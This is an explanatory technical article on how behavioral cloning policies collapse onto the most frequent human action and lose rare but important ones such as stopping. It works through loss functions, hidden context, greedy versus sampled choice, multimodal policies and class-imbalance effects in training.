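# Collapse onto the most frequent human action in behavioral cloning, and its safety implications

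## What it means to imitate people by supervised learning

Behavioral cloning is a machine-learning method in which a model learns to act by predicting what a person did. Someone drives a car, plays a game or moves a robot arm while a computer records each situation and the person's action. Training adjusts the model to give the recorded actions high probability, and the model then acts on its own predictions. The method goes back at least to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's 1988 system for driving from camera images. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes today's large-scale robot control as relying mainly on behavioral cloning and other imitation learning.

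Models trained this way often repeat the person's most common action and lose the rarer ones that depend on context, such as braking, correcting a mistake, refusing a request or asking a question. Those rarer actions are a good part of what makes a person careful. The failure is therefore relevant to the AI safety argument that a system which imitates careful people will be roughly as safe as they are.

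### Demonstrations, policies and the log loss

A demonstration records one run through a task as an alternating sequence of situations and the actions the person took. The most direct way to collect demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot or game character with a joystick or keyboard. Behavioral cloning usually cuts these runs into pairs of situation and action and shuffles them. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the standard training objective treats the pairs as independent, although consecutive decisions are not. The pairs also don't include a reward or the person's reason for acting.

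Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent for a first-person shooter on 5.5 million frames, or 95 hours, of people's play on public servers. Each situation was a cropped and shrunken screenshot, and each action was what the player did with the keys and mouse at that moment, recorded 16 times a second. The servers did not expose the players' keystrokes, so Pearce and Zhu wrote rules to infer them (for example, if the ammunition count dropped, the player had fired). They then trained the agent further on a few hours of cleanly logged play by one strong player.

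The model learns a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s). In practice the policy is a neural network. A language model is also a policy if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats text generation as one of the settings to which the theory of imitation applies.

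Training needs a number for how badly the policy predicted each recorded action. For a choice among distinct actions the standard one is the log loss:

loss = −ln π(a | s)

where a is the action the person took. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. Training searches for the network settings that make the average loss over all recorded pairs as small as possible. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the same formula for modern robot policies, with two additions: the situation includes recent history and the task instruction, and the "action" may be a short sequence of movements.

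The choice of loss affects whether a policy keeps a person's less common actions. The simplest version of behavioral cloning in Foster and colleagues uses a loss that counts wrong guesses. Suppose a person facing the same situation many times brakes in three cases out of four. A policy minimizes the count of wrong guesses by predicting braking every time. It minimizes the log loss by giving braking a probability of 0.75, which leaves a probability of 0.25 for the less common choice.

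Whether an agent ever takes a less common human action depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. If it samples, it takes an action with a probability of 0.1 about one time in ten. Under greedy choice, it always takes the most probable action, so it never takes an action at 0.1 if another is likelier. Pearce and Zhu needed both methods in one agent. They chose the movement keys and the mouse greedily because sampling them made the character move in jerks. They sampled reloading, jumping and firing because the probabilities for these actions seldom rose above 0.5, the threshold at which greedy choice would press the key. Under greedy choice, the agent would hardly ever have fired its weapon. Some definitions of behavioral cloning assume greedy choice. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), for example, describes the method as learning to predict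 the most likely action in a given state.

### A supervisor who mostly continues

In an invented example, a supervisor watches an automated process and at each recorded moment either lets it continue or stops it. The record contains 10,000 decisions, and a warning sign is visible in some of the situations.

| | Continue | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign visible | 120 | 380 | 500 |
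| No warning sign | 9,480 | 20 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of the supervisor's actions, meaning how often each occurs in the data as a whole. The supervisor continues 96% of the time and stops 4% of the time. We call the most frequent action, here "continue", the dominant action.

The other two rows give conditional distributions, which describe how often each action occurs in a particular situation. The supervisor stops in 380 of 500 cases (76%) when the sign is visible, and in 20 of 9,500 (about 0.2%) when it is not. Nearly all of the supervisor's skill is reflected in the difference between these two rows, which the marginal distribution does not capture. The supervisor presumably had reasons for the 20 stops without a visible sign too, but the record does not include them.

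A model that always continues agrees with the supervisor in 9,600 of 10,000 decisions, so it is 96% accurate. But it is useless, because a supervisor's job is to stop the process when necessary. A policy that stops exactly when the sign is visible would be far better, yet it would agree with the supervisor in 9,860 decisions, so its accuracy would be only 2.6 percentage points higher.

### Action collapse and how to measure it

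Action collapse means that a learned policy chooses the dominant action much more often than the demonstrators did, including in situations where they chose something else. The always-continue model is the extreme case, but milder cases are more common. For example, a policy might stop in only a quarter of the situations where the supervisor stopped.

Collapse is easier to see in the rate of the rare action than in the rate of the dominant one. If people continue 96% of the time and stop 4% of the time, a fully collapsed policy raises the rate of continuing only slightly, to 100%, but reduces the rate of stopping to zero. A first measure of collapse is therefore the rate ratio, defined as the share of situations in which the model takes the rare action divided by the share in which people took it. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio near 0 means the model takes the action far less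 often than people did. Both shares have to come from the same situations, because a model running on its own may meet fewer hazards than the supervisor did, in which case a low stopping rate may be sensible.

The rate ratio doesn't measure whether a model takes the rare action in the right situations. A model that has learned only the marginal distribution and samples from it stops at random 4% of the time, so its rate ratio is 1, but it would stop in only about 16 of the 400 situations in which the supervisor stopped. A second measure is therefore needed. Recall is the share of cases where the rare action was right in which the model took it. It is 4% for the random stopper, 0% for the always-continue model, and 95% (380 of 400) for the policy that follows the sign. That policy has a rate ratio of 1.25 because it also stops in the 120 cases where the supervisor saw the sign and carried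 on. Recall isn't enough by itself either, because a model that always stops scores 100%, and only its rate ratio of 25 shows that it stops too often.

The figures above use the simplest standard, which counts the human's own choice as right. But demonstrators hesitate and make mistakes, and some of the 400 stops may have been unnecessary. Where there is an independent standard, such as whether an accident would have happened without the stop, recall against that standard is more informative.

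The random stopper and the always-continue model could be the same network, with actions chosen differently. A network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.04 everywhere stops at random under sampling and never stops under greedy choice. In both cases, the sign has no effect on when it stops.

A policy can also ignore part of its input without collapsing onto a single action. *LangForce* (2026) describes robot policies that choose actions from the camera image and ignore the language instruction. It expresses this as a collapse in the conditional mutual information between instruction and action, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other when the image is already known. Such a robot may still perform many different actions, so its action rates can look normal while it does the wrong task.

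The terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "Action Collapse" for something unrelated and desirable. There, the term refers to a regular geometric arrangement that can appear in the last layer of a network during reinforcement learning, when the network's internal responses to situations with the same best action bunch together.

### Failures that resemble it

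*Compounding errors.* A cloned policy makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation the demonstrators rarely visited. Its training data contain few examples of such situations, so its next prediction is worse, and it drifts further. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions bring about is called covariate shift. Errors compound only once the policy acts, but action collapse can show up earlier, when the model is tested on the recordings. For example, the always-continue model predicts the wrong action in all 400 recorded situations where the supervisor stopped.

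Testing a model on human recordings held out from training can therefore help to tell the two failures apart, but it cannot show that a policy works. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, a clone matched the expert's choice of maneuver in 98.0% of held-out frames but completed none of its 60 missions. The average loss on held-out data can also mislead. When Park and Levine trained simulated robot arms on scripted demonstrations built to resemble human ones, success rates generally did not fall as the held-out loss got worse, and the policies with the lowest held-out loss did substantially worse than the final ones. In practice the two failures can worsen each other, because a policy that has lost its corrections cannot recover once it drifts.

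Many actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, and a common loss for these is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left and half by steering 20 degrees right. A policy that predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 40² = 1,600 the other half, an average of 800. A policy that predicts "straight ahead" has a squared error of 20² = 400 every time, so training favors it even though it hits the obstacle. In general, the average squared error is smallest when the policy predicts the mean of the conditional distribution, and, as *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes, that mean need not match anything a demonstrator did. Pearce and Zhu saw this in early experiments, where their agent aimed midway between two pathways. They got better results by dividing mouse movement into a fixed set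 of steps and predicting a probability for each.

Averaging produces an action that nobody took, whereas action collapse produces the one people took most often. "Continue" and "stop" have no midpoint, so a policy cannot average them. *Diffusion-2BC* adds that a real network, being finite, may settle on one of the valid options instead of the mean. If that option is the more common one, the result is hard to distinguish from action collapse. The terminology is also confusing, because *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for the averaging of "go left" and "go right", while work on language models uses it for a loss of variety in the outputs.

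*Training on the output of other models.* Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models trained on data generated by the previous generation of the model. Rare items disappear first, because an item with a probability below one in M appears on average less than once in a sample of M, and any item missing from the sample is lost to the next generation. When they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model in this way, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original human data in each round, performance degraded only slightly. This degradation is usually called model collapse, although *Position* (2025), a critique of the literature, finds that the term is used with several conflicting definitions.

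Model collapse and action collapse both remove what is rare, but model collapse needs a chain of models, while action collapse can happen in a single round of training on human data alone. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that a loop with no fresh human data ends, in the limit, with everything concentrated on one outcome, and that the probability of ending on a given outcome equals that outcome's original frequency. Applied to the supervisor's marginal distribution, the loop would end at "always continue" with a probability of 96% and at "always stop" with a probability of 4%, whereas action collapse, by definition, moves toward the dominant action.

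### One symptom, several causes

Action collapse has several causes. The record may lack whatever prompted the rare action. The loss may also give rare behavior little weight. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that standard behavioral cloning weights each kind of behavior by how often it occurs. The policy may rely on a misleading cue, such as its own previous action, or greedy choice may discard probabilities that the network learned correctly. These causes need different remedies, and the rate ratio and recall are not enough to identify which one a policy needs. For instance, switching from greedy choice to sampling can restore the rare action if the network has learned when it belongs, but a policy that never had access to the relevant cue will then stop at the right rate and mostly at the wrong moments.

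## When the most common action is the best available prediction

The training loss is an obvious suspect for action collapse. If 96% of the supervisor's recorded decisions are "continue", it seems that a policy could keep lowering its loss by predicting "continue" ever more firmly. With the log loss it can't. Suppose a situation comes up many times, the supervisor stops in a share q of the cases, and the policy gives stopping a probability p. The average loss is then

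−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. The best prediction is the person's own frequency in that situation, and the same holds for any number of actions. Overshooting has a price. On the supervisor's record, a policy that gives "continue" a probability of 96% everywhere has an average loss of 0.168 nats per decision (the nat is the unit of the log loss when the logarithm is the natural one). At 99% the loss is 0.194, and at 99.9% it is 0.277.

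A model trained perfectly with the log loss therefore learns the true distribution of actions given its input. Real training often falls short, for instance when a network fails to use a cue in its input. But collapse can follow even from perfect training, either because the input lacks the cue or because of how the agent turns probabilities into actions.

### Forward and reverse divergence

Researchers often describe behavioral cloning as "mode-covering", meaning that it spreads probability over all the peaks, or modes, in what people do. The idea rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical, and otherwise its value depends on which of the two comes first. With q(a) for the person's probabilities and p(a) for the policy's:

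forward KL = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) / p(a))

reverse KL = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Forward KL divergence averages over the supervisor's actions, and reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's. If the supervisor stops 4% of the time and the policy always continues, the forward divergence is infinite because the policy gives stopping zero probability. The reverse divergence is ln(1/0.96), or about 0.041. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models with rewards, describes collapse onto one mode as unpenalized under reverse KL. In this example, stopping does add nothing to the reverse divergence, but the total is still slightly above zero.

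Behavioral cloning minimizes the forward divergence. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that the log loss equals this divergence plus a constant, which reflects the randomness in the person's choices. The forward version is also practical because its average requires only samples of what the person did, which demonstrations provide. The reverse average requires the probability that the person would have taken the action the policy chose, which recordings don't contain. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) obtains it either by querying the expert during training or by training a second network to estimate it.

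Ke and colleagues think the extra trouble is often worthwhile. In their example, drivers pass a tree on the left or the right equally often, but the policy can only represent a single bell curve of fixed width, which cannot match that behavior. The best curve under the forward divergence spans both routes and the tree between them, whereas the best curve under the reverse divergence lies on one side. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also favors the reverse divergence as safer, though it produces less variety.

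Preferring a single mode seems right for the tree, since either side will do. For the supervisor, the same preference would remove every stop, with a penalty of 0.041. The two divergences also lead to different policies only when the policy can't match the person, because an exact match brings both to zero. And it isn't clear that the rival methods work because they seek a single mode. Ghasemipour and colleagues studied adversarial imitation, in which the policy learns by trial and error to produce behavior that a second network can't tell from the expert's. Unlike cloning, these methods lean toward single modes and also match the situations the expert visits. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that matching the situations contributed most to the better performance.

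The log loss penalizes collapse, and a policy that minimizes it assigns some probability to every action its demonstrators took. This is an advantage over reverse-KL objectives, which include the usual forms of preference training for language models.

### A cue that the model never receives

With the warning sign in its input, the best possible policy predicts "stop" with a probability of 76% when the sign is visible and about 0.2% when it isn't. Its average loss is 0.551 nats in the first kind of situation and 0.015 in the second, which gives

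0.05 × 0.551 + 0.95 × 0.015 ≈ 0.042 nats per decision.

Now suppose the camera points the wrong way and the sign never appears in the recordings. All 10,000 situations look alike to the model, so the conditional distribution given its input is the marginal distribution. The best policy predicts "stop" with a probability of 4% everywhere, and its loss is 0.168 nats. The difference of 0.126 nats is the information the sign carried about the supervisor's decisions. A larger network can't recover that information, and neither can more recordings, which would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

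In general, if c is some context that the person knew about and the model's input lacks, perfect cloning produces

π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) π_human(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over the possible contexts. The clone behaves like an average of the person's behavior across contexts. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, turned this into a defense against copying. They trained two policies to walk to a corner of a 10-by-10 grid, losing one point per step, and picked one of the two at random for each walk. The recordings didn't say which. The pair averaged −15.27 points, while a clone of a million recorded steps averaged −45.18. The two policies had learned to be hard to clone, with detours and pauses chosen so that their average would be useless, so this is close to a worst case. Human demonstrators don't do that on purpose.

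But they do use information that the recording misses. In causal inference, the harmful kind is called an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and how well it turns out. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones filming highway traffic from above. The footage shows each car's speed and position, which a model could use to learn when drivers accelerate. The drivers, however, were also watching the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone can't see.

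*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a simple example of this, in which the car in front slows down half the time. The driver accelerates only when that car isn't slowing, and earns the full reward every time. The clone can't see the car's tail light, so it accelerates at random half the time. It accelerates exactly as often as the driver but earns half the reward.

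A small change to the numbers turns this into action collapse. If the car in front slows down only 4% of the time, a clone that samples in the driver's proportions does the right thing in 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, of cases, while a clone that always accelerates does so in 96%. Given what the footage contains, always accelerating is the best available policy on average, even though it means accelerating every time the car in front brakes.

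Missing information isn't always harmful. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that cloning is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's results if and only if some set of the model's inputs accounts for every link between action and outcome other than the action's own effect. If the tail light had influenced the driver but made no difference to what counts as good driving, cloning from the footage would have matched the driver's results. *RAIL* (2026) gives a simpler sufficient condition for a student policy that learns from a better-informed teacher: given what the student sees, the teacher's extra information doesn't affect what the teacher does. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the shortfall that can result when this condition fails.

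The natural remedy is to record more. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) notes that human drivers hear horns and screeching tires, particularly in dangerous moments, while many driving datasets are silent. In one of its examples, a full view of the cars behind and to the side makes up for the missing sound. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the history of each run to fill in part of what is missing. But more inputs can also make imitation slightly worse. Bareinboim and colleagues cloned demonstrators in 10,000 randomly generated causal models for each of several causal structures. In one structure, using every available variable left an average gap of 0.13% from the demonstrator's performance, against 0.04% with a well-chosen subset.

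### Greedy choice

Collapse can also begin after training, when the agent turns a probability into an action. Suppose the sign is in the input but blurred, and stopping is right in 30% of situations that look like this. A well-trained policy gives "stop" a probability of 0.3. An agent that samples from the policy stops in 30% of these situations, but one that always takes the most probable action (greedy choice) never stops.

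Greedy choice is nonetheless the more accurate rule. In 1,000 blurred situations, the sampling agent stops about 300 times, but only about 90 of those stops are correct, because the image doesn't show which 300 situations require one. It also continues correctly about 490 times, for a total of about 580 correct decisions. The greedy agent makes 700 correct decisions without ever stopping, so anyone who chooses between the two by accuracy will choose it.

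Most language models sample with a temperature T, which usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a temperature near 0 amounts to greedy choice, and settings in between make less likely actions rarer without eliminating them. At a temperature of 0.5, the 30% chance of stopping falls to 15.5%, and at 0.25 it falls to 3.3%, so a modest-looking setting can remove most of a minority action's probability.

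Because of this effect, Pearce and Zhu had to sample whether their agent fired its weapon in a shooter game. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) reports that an agent that always took the most probable action fell back on the expert's most common one. It could get stuck alternating between left and right, and sampling got it out of such loops.

### Steering angles and other quantities

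When the action is a quantity, the loss function can build something like greedy choice into the network itself. Squared error leads the policy to predict the mean of what people did, as with the driver who steers into the obstacle. Absolute error, the distance between the predicted and recorded values, leads it to predict the median. Raising the prediction slightly increases the error by that amount for every recorded value below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every value above it, so the total error is lowest when half of the values lie on each side.

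Suppose that, in situations that look alike to the model, drivers left the brake alone 90% of the time and pressed it to 80% of its range the other 10%. The mean is an 8% press, which is too weak to stop a car in an emergency and a nuisance the rest of the time. The median is zero, because a value that makes up more than half of the data is always the median, however extreme the other values are. Sampling can't recover the hard presses either, because the network outputs a single number rather than a distribution. Joystick and pedal recordings are prone to a median of zero because people at rest produce long runs of exact zeros.

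Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, note that squared error, too, can pull a policy toward frequent actions, and that it can also produce actions nobody took. The remedy is a policy that can represent several peaks, usually called a multi-modal policy. Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, sort the recorded actions into clusters. A network predicts a probability for each cluster, the agent samples a cluster, and the network then adds a fine adjustment. They tested this on 1,000 scripted demonstrations in which a robot arm pushed two blocks into two squares, starting with each block half the time. Their policy put both blocks in place in 71% of runs. None of the six other methods, including a plain network with squared error, put both blocks in place in any run.

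A diffusion policy does not use clusters. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an action, so different starting noise gives different actions. Pearce and colleagues built a simple arcade claw game and generated demonstrations by computer, each showing a successful grab at a randomly chosen toy. The squared-error policy could reach for the gap between toys, while the diffusion policy reproduced the spread of the demonstrated grabs. They also point out that using too few clusters can make important actions unavailable, which is a particular risk for rare ones.

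Even these policies can lose modes. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied two families of them in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. Some policies use a hidden code to choose between modes. If a common training penalty on that code is too strong, it removes the information that tells the modes apart. Diffusion-type policies can't give substantial probability to many well-separated actions if their map from noise to action is too smooth.

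Developers may also favor likely actions on purpose. Pearce and colleagues proposed drawing several candidate actions and keeping the one in the densest region, which avoids stray actions. In the claw game, where every toy was equally popular, this procedure preserved both modes. If one toy were much more popular, it would tend to pick that toy. They also tried guidance, which does the opposite by favoring actions specific to the current observation over actions that are common everywhere. Guidance made the policy pick less common actions and lowered its performance.

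Researchers disagree about how much multimodal policies help in ordinary robot tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, with simple regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Regression did about as well on most tasks and fell behind mainly on those that needed high precision. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success from 97% to 95% on one task and from 80% to 76% on another, small drops that would be hard to explain if the samples had formed distinct clusters. Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons gave the newer policies better networks. Datres and colleagues also found little multimodality in standard simulated benchmarks. *MARS Policy* (2026) responds by adding randomness only at points in a task with several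 good options.

We can learn little from these results about rare and necessary actions, because a policy needs only one action that works to succeed on a benchmark that scores task success. But they do mean that a diffusion policy's success on such benchmarks is poor evidence that it has kept the rare actions.

Hidden context is the more basic limit. Datres and colleagues list several reasons why people act differently in seemingly identical situations, including different styles, equally good options, and factors missing from the observation. A multi-modal policy handles the first two well because it can learn to pass the tree on either side. But if the warning sign is missing from the input, even a perfect diffusion policy learns only that the supervisor stops 4% of the time, so it stops at random at that rate.

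### When the rare actions are mistakes

When the rare actions are mistakes, as they often are, there is a good case for greedy choice. For example, if a chess position has one good move and ten bad ones, and weak players each find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise blunder at random, each bad move has a probability of 6%. A clone that samples from these probabilities also finds the good move 40% of the time, while a greedy clone finds it every time. Greedy choice in effect takes a vote among the demonstrators and picks the move with the most votes, so it avoids mistakes that are scattered across many moves.

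In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that if each demonstrator is equally likely to label any given situation, a clone that samples from the learned distribution can't beat the best demonstrator, because its expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores. It can do so at a low temperature. They tested this by training chess models on human games from Lichess, using only players rated below a cutoff. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

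Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that they blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the training data, and the recorded moves did vary less in common positions. A majority vote removes only the errors that people don't share. If most players in a position fall for the same trap, a greedy clone falls for it every time. It also ignores a threat that only a few of them see.

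Maia is another family of chess models, each cloned from human players in a narrow rating band, such as 1100–1200. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used three of them as opponents to calibrate the chess engine that was their benchmark. They chose Maia to provide humanlike play at a known level, so those matches don't test the majority-vote effect.

Whether collapse does harm depends on whether the rare action carries information about the situation. If the supervisor's 20 stops without a visible sign were accidental, they carry no information about the process, and a policy that drops them is an improvement. If the supervisor stopped because of the smell of smoke, those stops are the most valuable entries in the record. The pairs of situation and action can't show which explanation is correct, because both give the same frequency of 0.2%.

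Other evidence can show whether a supervisor's stops without a recorded sign of a fault were accidents or responses to a cue that the recording lacks. One could check whether faults turned up more often after those stops. One could also have two supervisors watch the same process independently. If each stopped it 20 times by accident in the 9,500 situations without a recorded sign, the expected number of times both stopped it at the same moment would be 20 × 20 / 9,500, or about 0.04. Even three or four shared stops would point strongly to an unrecorded cue.

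### Taking the costs into account

Neither sampling nor greedy choice considers what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that stopping is right. Continuing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed stop, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false stop. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + cost of a missed stop).

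If both errors carry the same loss, the threshold is 50%, and the rule matches greedy choice between two actions. If a false stop has a loss of 1 and a missed stop has a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the 1,000 blurred situations, where p is 30%, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | False stops | Missed stops | Right decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0 | 300 | 700 | 6,000 |
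| Sampling | 210 | 210 | 580 | 4,410 |
| Stop if p is above 4.8% | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

The rule that takes the least compute is also the least accurate. All three rules use the same network, so a team that finds its policy never stops may be able to fix the problem by switching rules, without retraining.

If p comes from a cloned policy, it estimates how often the person would stop, which isn't quite the chance that stopping is right. A careful supervisor already stops on suspicion because a missed stop is so harmful. Weighting that supervisor's frequencies by the losses from each error would count those losses twice and make the agent stop too often. The rule is sound if p comes from an independent standard, such as whether a fault was present, or if the losses are defined for departures from what the supervisor would have done.

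A threshold can't replace a missing cue. Suppose the supervisor's choices are correct, and the penalties are still 1 for a false stop and 20 for a missed stop. When the sign is hidden from the agent, p is 4% in every situation, just under the threshold, so the agent never stops. It misses 400 stops, for a total penalty of 8,000. Raising the penalty for a missed stop to 25 would lower the threshold to 3.8%, and the agent would stop all 10,000 times. With the sign in its input and the original penalties, the agent stops whenever the sign is visible. It makes 120 false stops and misses 20 stops, for a total penalty of 520.

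## Why rare behavior is learned poorly even when its cues are visible

A policy can fail to stop even when the warning sign is visible. The figures for the supervisor assumed that training finds the best policy the input allows. Real training ends a little short of that, and the remaining error can fall mostly on rare behavior. A network may also rely on another cue that predicted the action just as well in the recordings. When a situation looks unlike anything in the recordings, it may output the marginal distribution of actions.

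### How little the loss depends on rare behavior

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey analyze the first problem in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*. They divide a person's conduct into k behaviors, each with its own set of situations, such as heading for a goal and steering around an obstacle. Let ρᵢ be the share of the recorded pairs that belong to behavior i, and let Eᵢ be the policy's average KL divergence from the person on those pairs. Training then minimizes

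L = ρ₁E₁ + ρ₂E₂ + … + ρₖEₖ

This L is the part of the log loss that better training could still remove, because it leaves out the randomness in the person's own choices. None of the terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed L, which means that

Eᵢ ≤ L / ρᵢ

If training ends with L at 0.01, the error can be as high as 0.5 on a behavior that makes up 2% of the data, but only about 0.0102 on one that makes up 98%.

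In the supervisor's record, the sign is visible in 5% of decisions, so an L of 0.01 allows an error of 0.2 in those situations. That is enough to lower the predicted probability of stopping from 76% to 45%. The policy's average loss is then 0.052 nats, compared with 0.042 for the best possible policy and 0.168 for one that ignores the sign, so training has achieved 92% of the possible improvement. But if the policy always chooses the most probable action, it still never stops, even when the sign is visible.

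The bound is only an upper limit and doesn't show where the error ends up. If L reaches zero, the policy matches every behavior perfectly, however rare. The argument therefore applies only when the fit is imperfect, which can happen because the network is too small, training ends early, or large network weights are penalized. The fit is never perfect in new situations, where the policy also has fewer examples of rare behavior to generalize from.

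Parekh and colleagues also prove an exact result, but for a very simple policy whose action is a single learned number θ times the state, plus noise. If each behavior has its own value θᵢ and makes up a share ρᵢ of the data, cloning learns the weighted average Σ ρᵢθᵢ. With a value of 1 for 90% of the data and −1 for the rest, the policy learns 0.8. Equal weights would give 0, which suits neither behavior. This is the averaging problem again, and a network that can distinguish the two kinds of situation doesn't have to compromise between them.

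The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one task, it lifted a red block from the left, middle or right of a table. In the other, it opened a drawer if a light bulb was on and pushed a slider if the bulb was off. The balanced datasets had 21 demonstrations for each block position and 15 for each state of the bulb. The imbalanced datasets had the same totals, but with 9 demonstrations for one block position and 27 for each of the others, or 10 for one bulb state and 20 for the other. In all five comparisons, the policies trained on imbalanced data did significantly worse at the behavior with fewer demonstrations. An imbalance of two or three to one was enough to cause this, and the supervisor's is larger, at 24 continues for every stop.

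Using fewer demonstrations of a behavior reduces their variety as well as their weight in the loss. To separate the two effects, Parekh and colleagues repeated the scarce demonstrations until every behavior had equal weight. In four of the five cases, the result did not differ significantly from training on truly balanced data, so low weight seems to have been the main problem. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often obstructed the arm. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the policy needed more varied examples there and overfitted to the repeated ones.

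Weighting behaviors equally also assumes that they are equally hard to learn. Re-Mix, an earlier method, is meant to correct for this. It trains a reference policy on the original data, then gives more weight to behaviors on which the new policy's loss is high compared with the reference. In the bulb task, it made the policy better at the rare slider movement than balanced data did, but worse at the drawer. It also did badly when a third of the demonstrations were poor. In the block task, it raised their weight from 33% to 53%, and success fell.

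Parekh and colleagues propose a method that first estimates the lowest loss each behavior could reach if training made the best use of all the data, then uses that estimate as its target. The method gave the poor demonstrations a weight of only 6% and did better in the block task, but the differences in the bulb task were not significant. It still fell somewhat short of weights chosen by hand. They also point out that a robot can imitate two behaviors equally well and still succeed at one more often than the other. For example, throwing a ball at a moving target takes more precision than dropping one into a large bin.

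The results with poor demonstrations suggest that a rule meant to preserve caution by favoring whatever is hard to imitate may also favor mistakes. If the rule instead discounts behavior with a high minimum loss, it may discard precautions whose triggers the recording only partly captures, because those also look erratic.

### Slow progress on infrequent actions

Rare behavior can also take longer to learn. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly changes the network's weights in the direction that most reduces the average loss, so a rare kind of example has little influence on each step. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each class has its own adjustable number. After t steps of size α, the remaining error for a class with frequency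 π is

(1 − απ)ᵗ

times its starting value. With a step size of 1, a class with 98% of the data is down to 2% of its initial error after one step, while a class with 2% of the data needs 194 steps to get there. Larger steps are not a way out, because they soon make learning unstable for the common class.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2 language model, where plain gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words. They also added about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half the data. With Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models, the model learned both halves. Adam rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the effect of frequency.

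Imbalance alone doesn't always slow learning. If the examples have almost nothing in common, the network learns each one separately, and gradient descent fits them all quickly. When imbalance does slow learning, the problem is easier to miss in a record like the supervisor's than in language. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, so failing to learn them visibly raises the average loss. With only two actions, as Kunstner and colleagues note, the rare one may be only 1% of the data, so failing to learn it barely raises the average.

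Adam doesn't fully remove the disadvantage. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of an update across its directions. Both learned frequent facts well, but Muon learned rare ones better. In the paper's simplified model, Adam could learn common items much better than rare ones, depending on how the network represented them. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also reports better accuracy on rare classes with Muon than with a standard variant of Adam.

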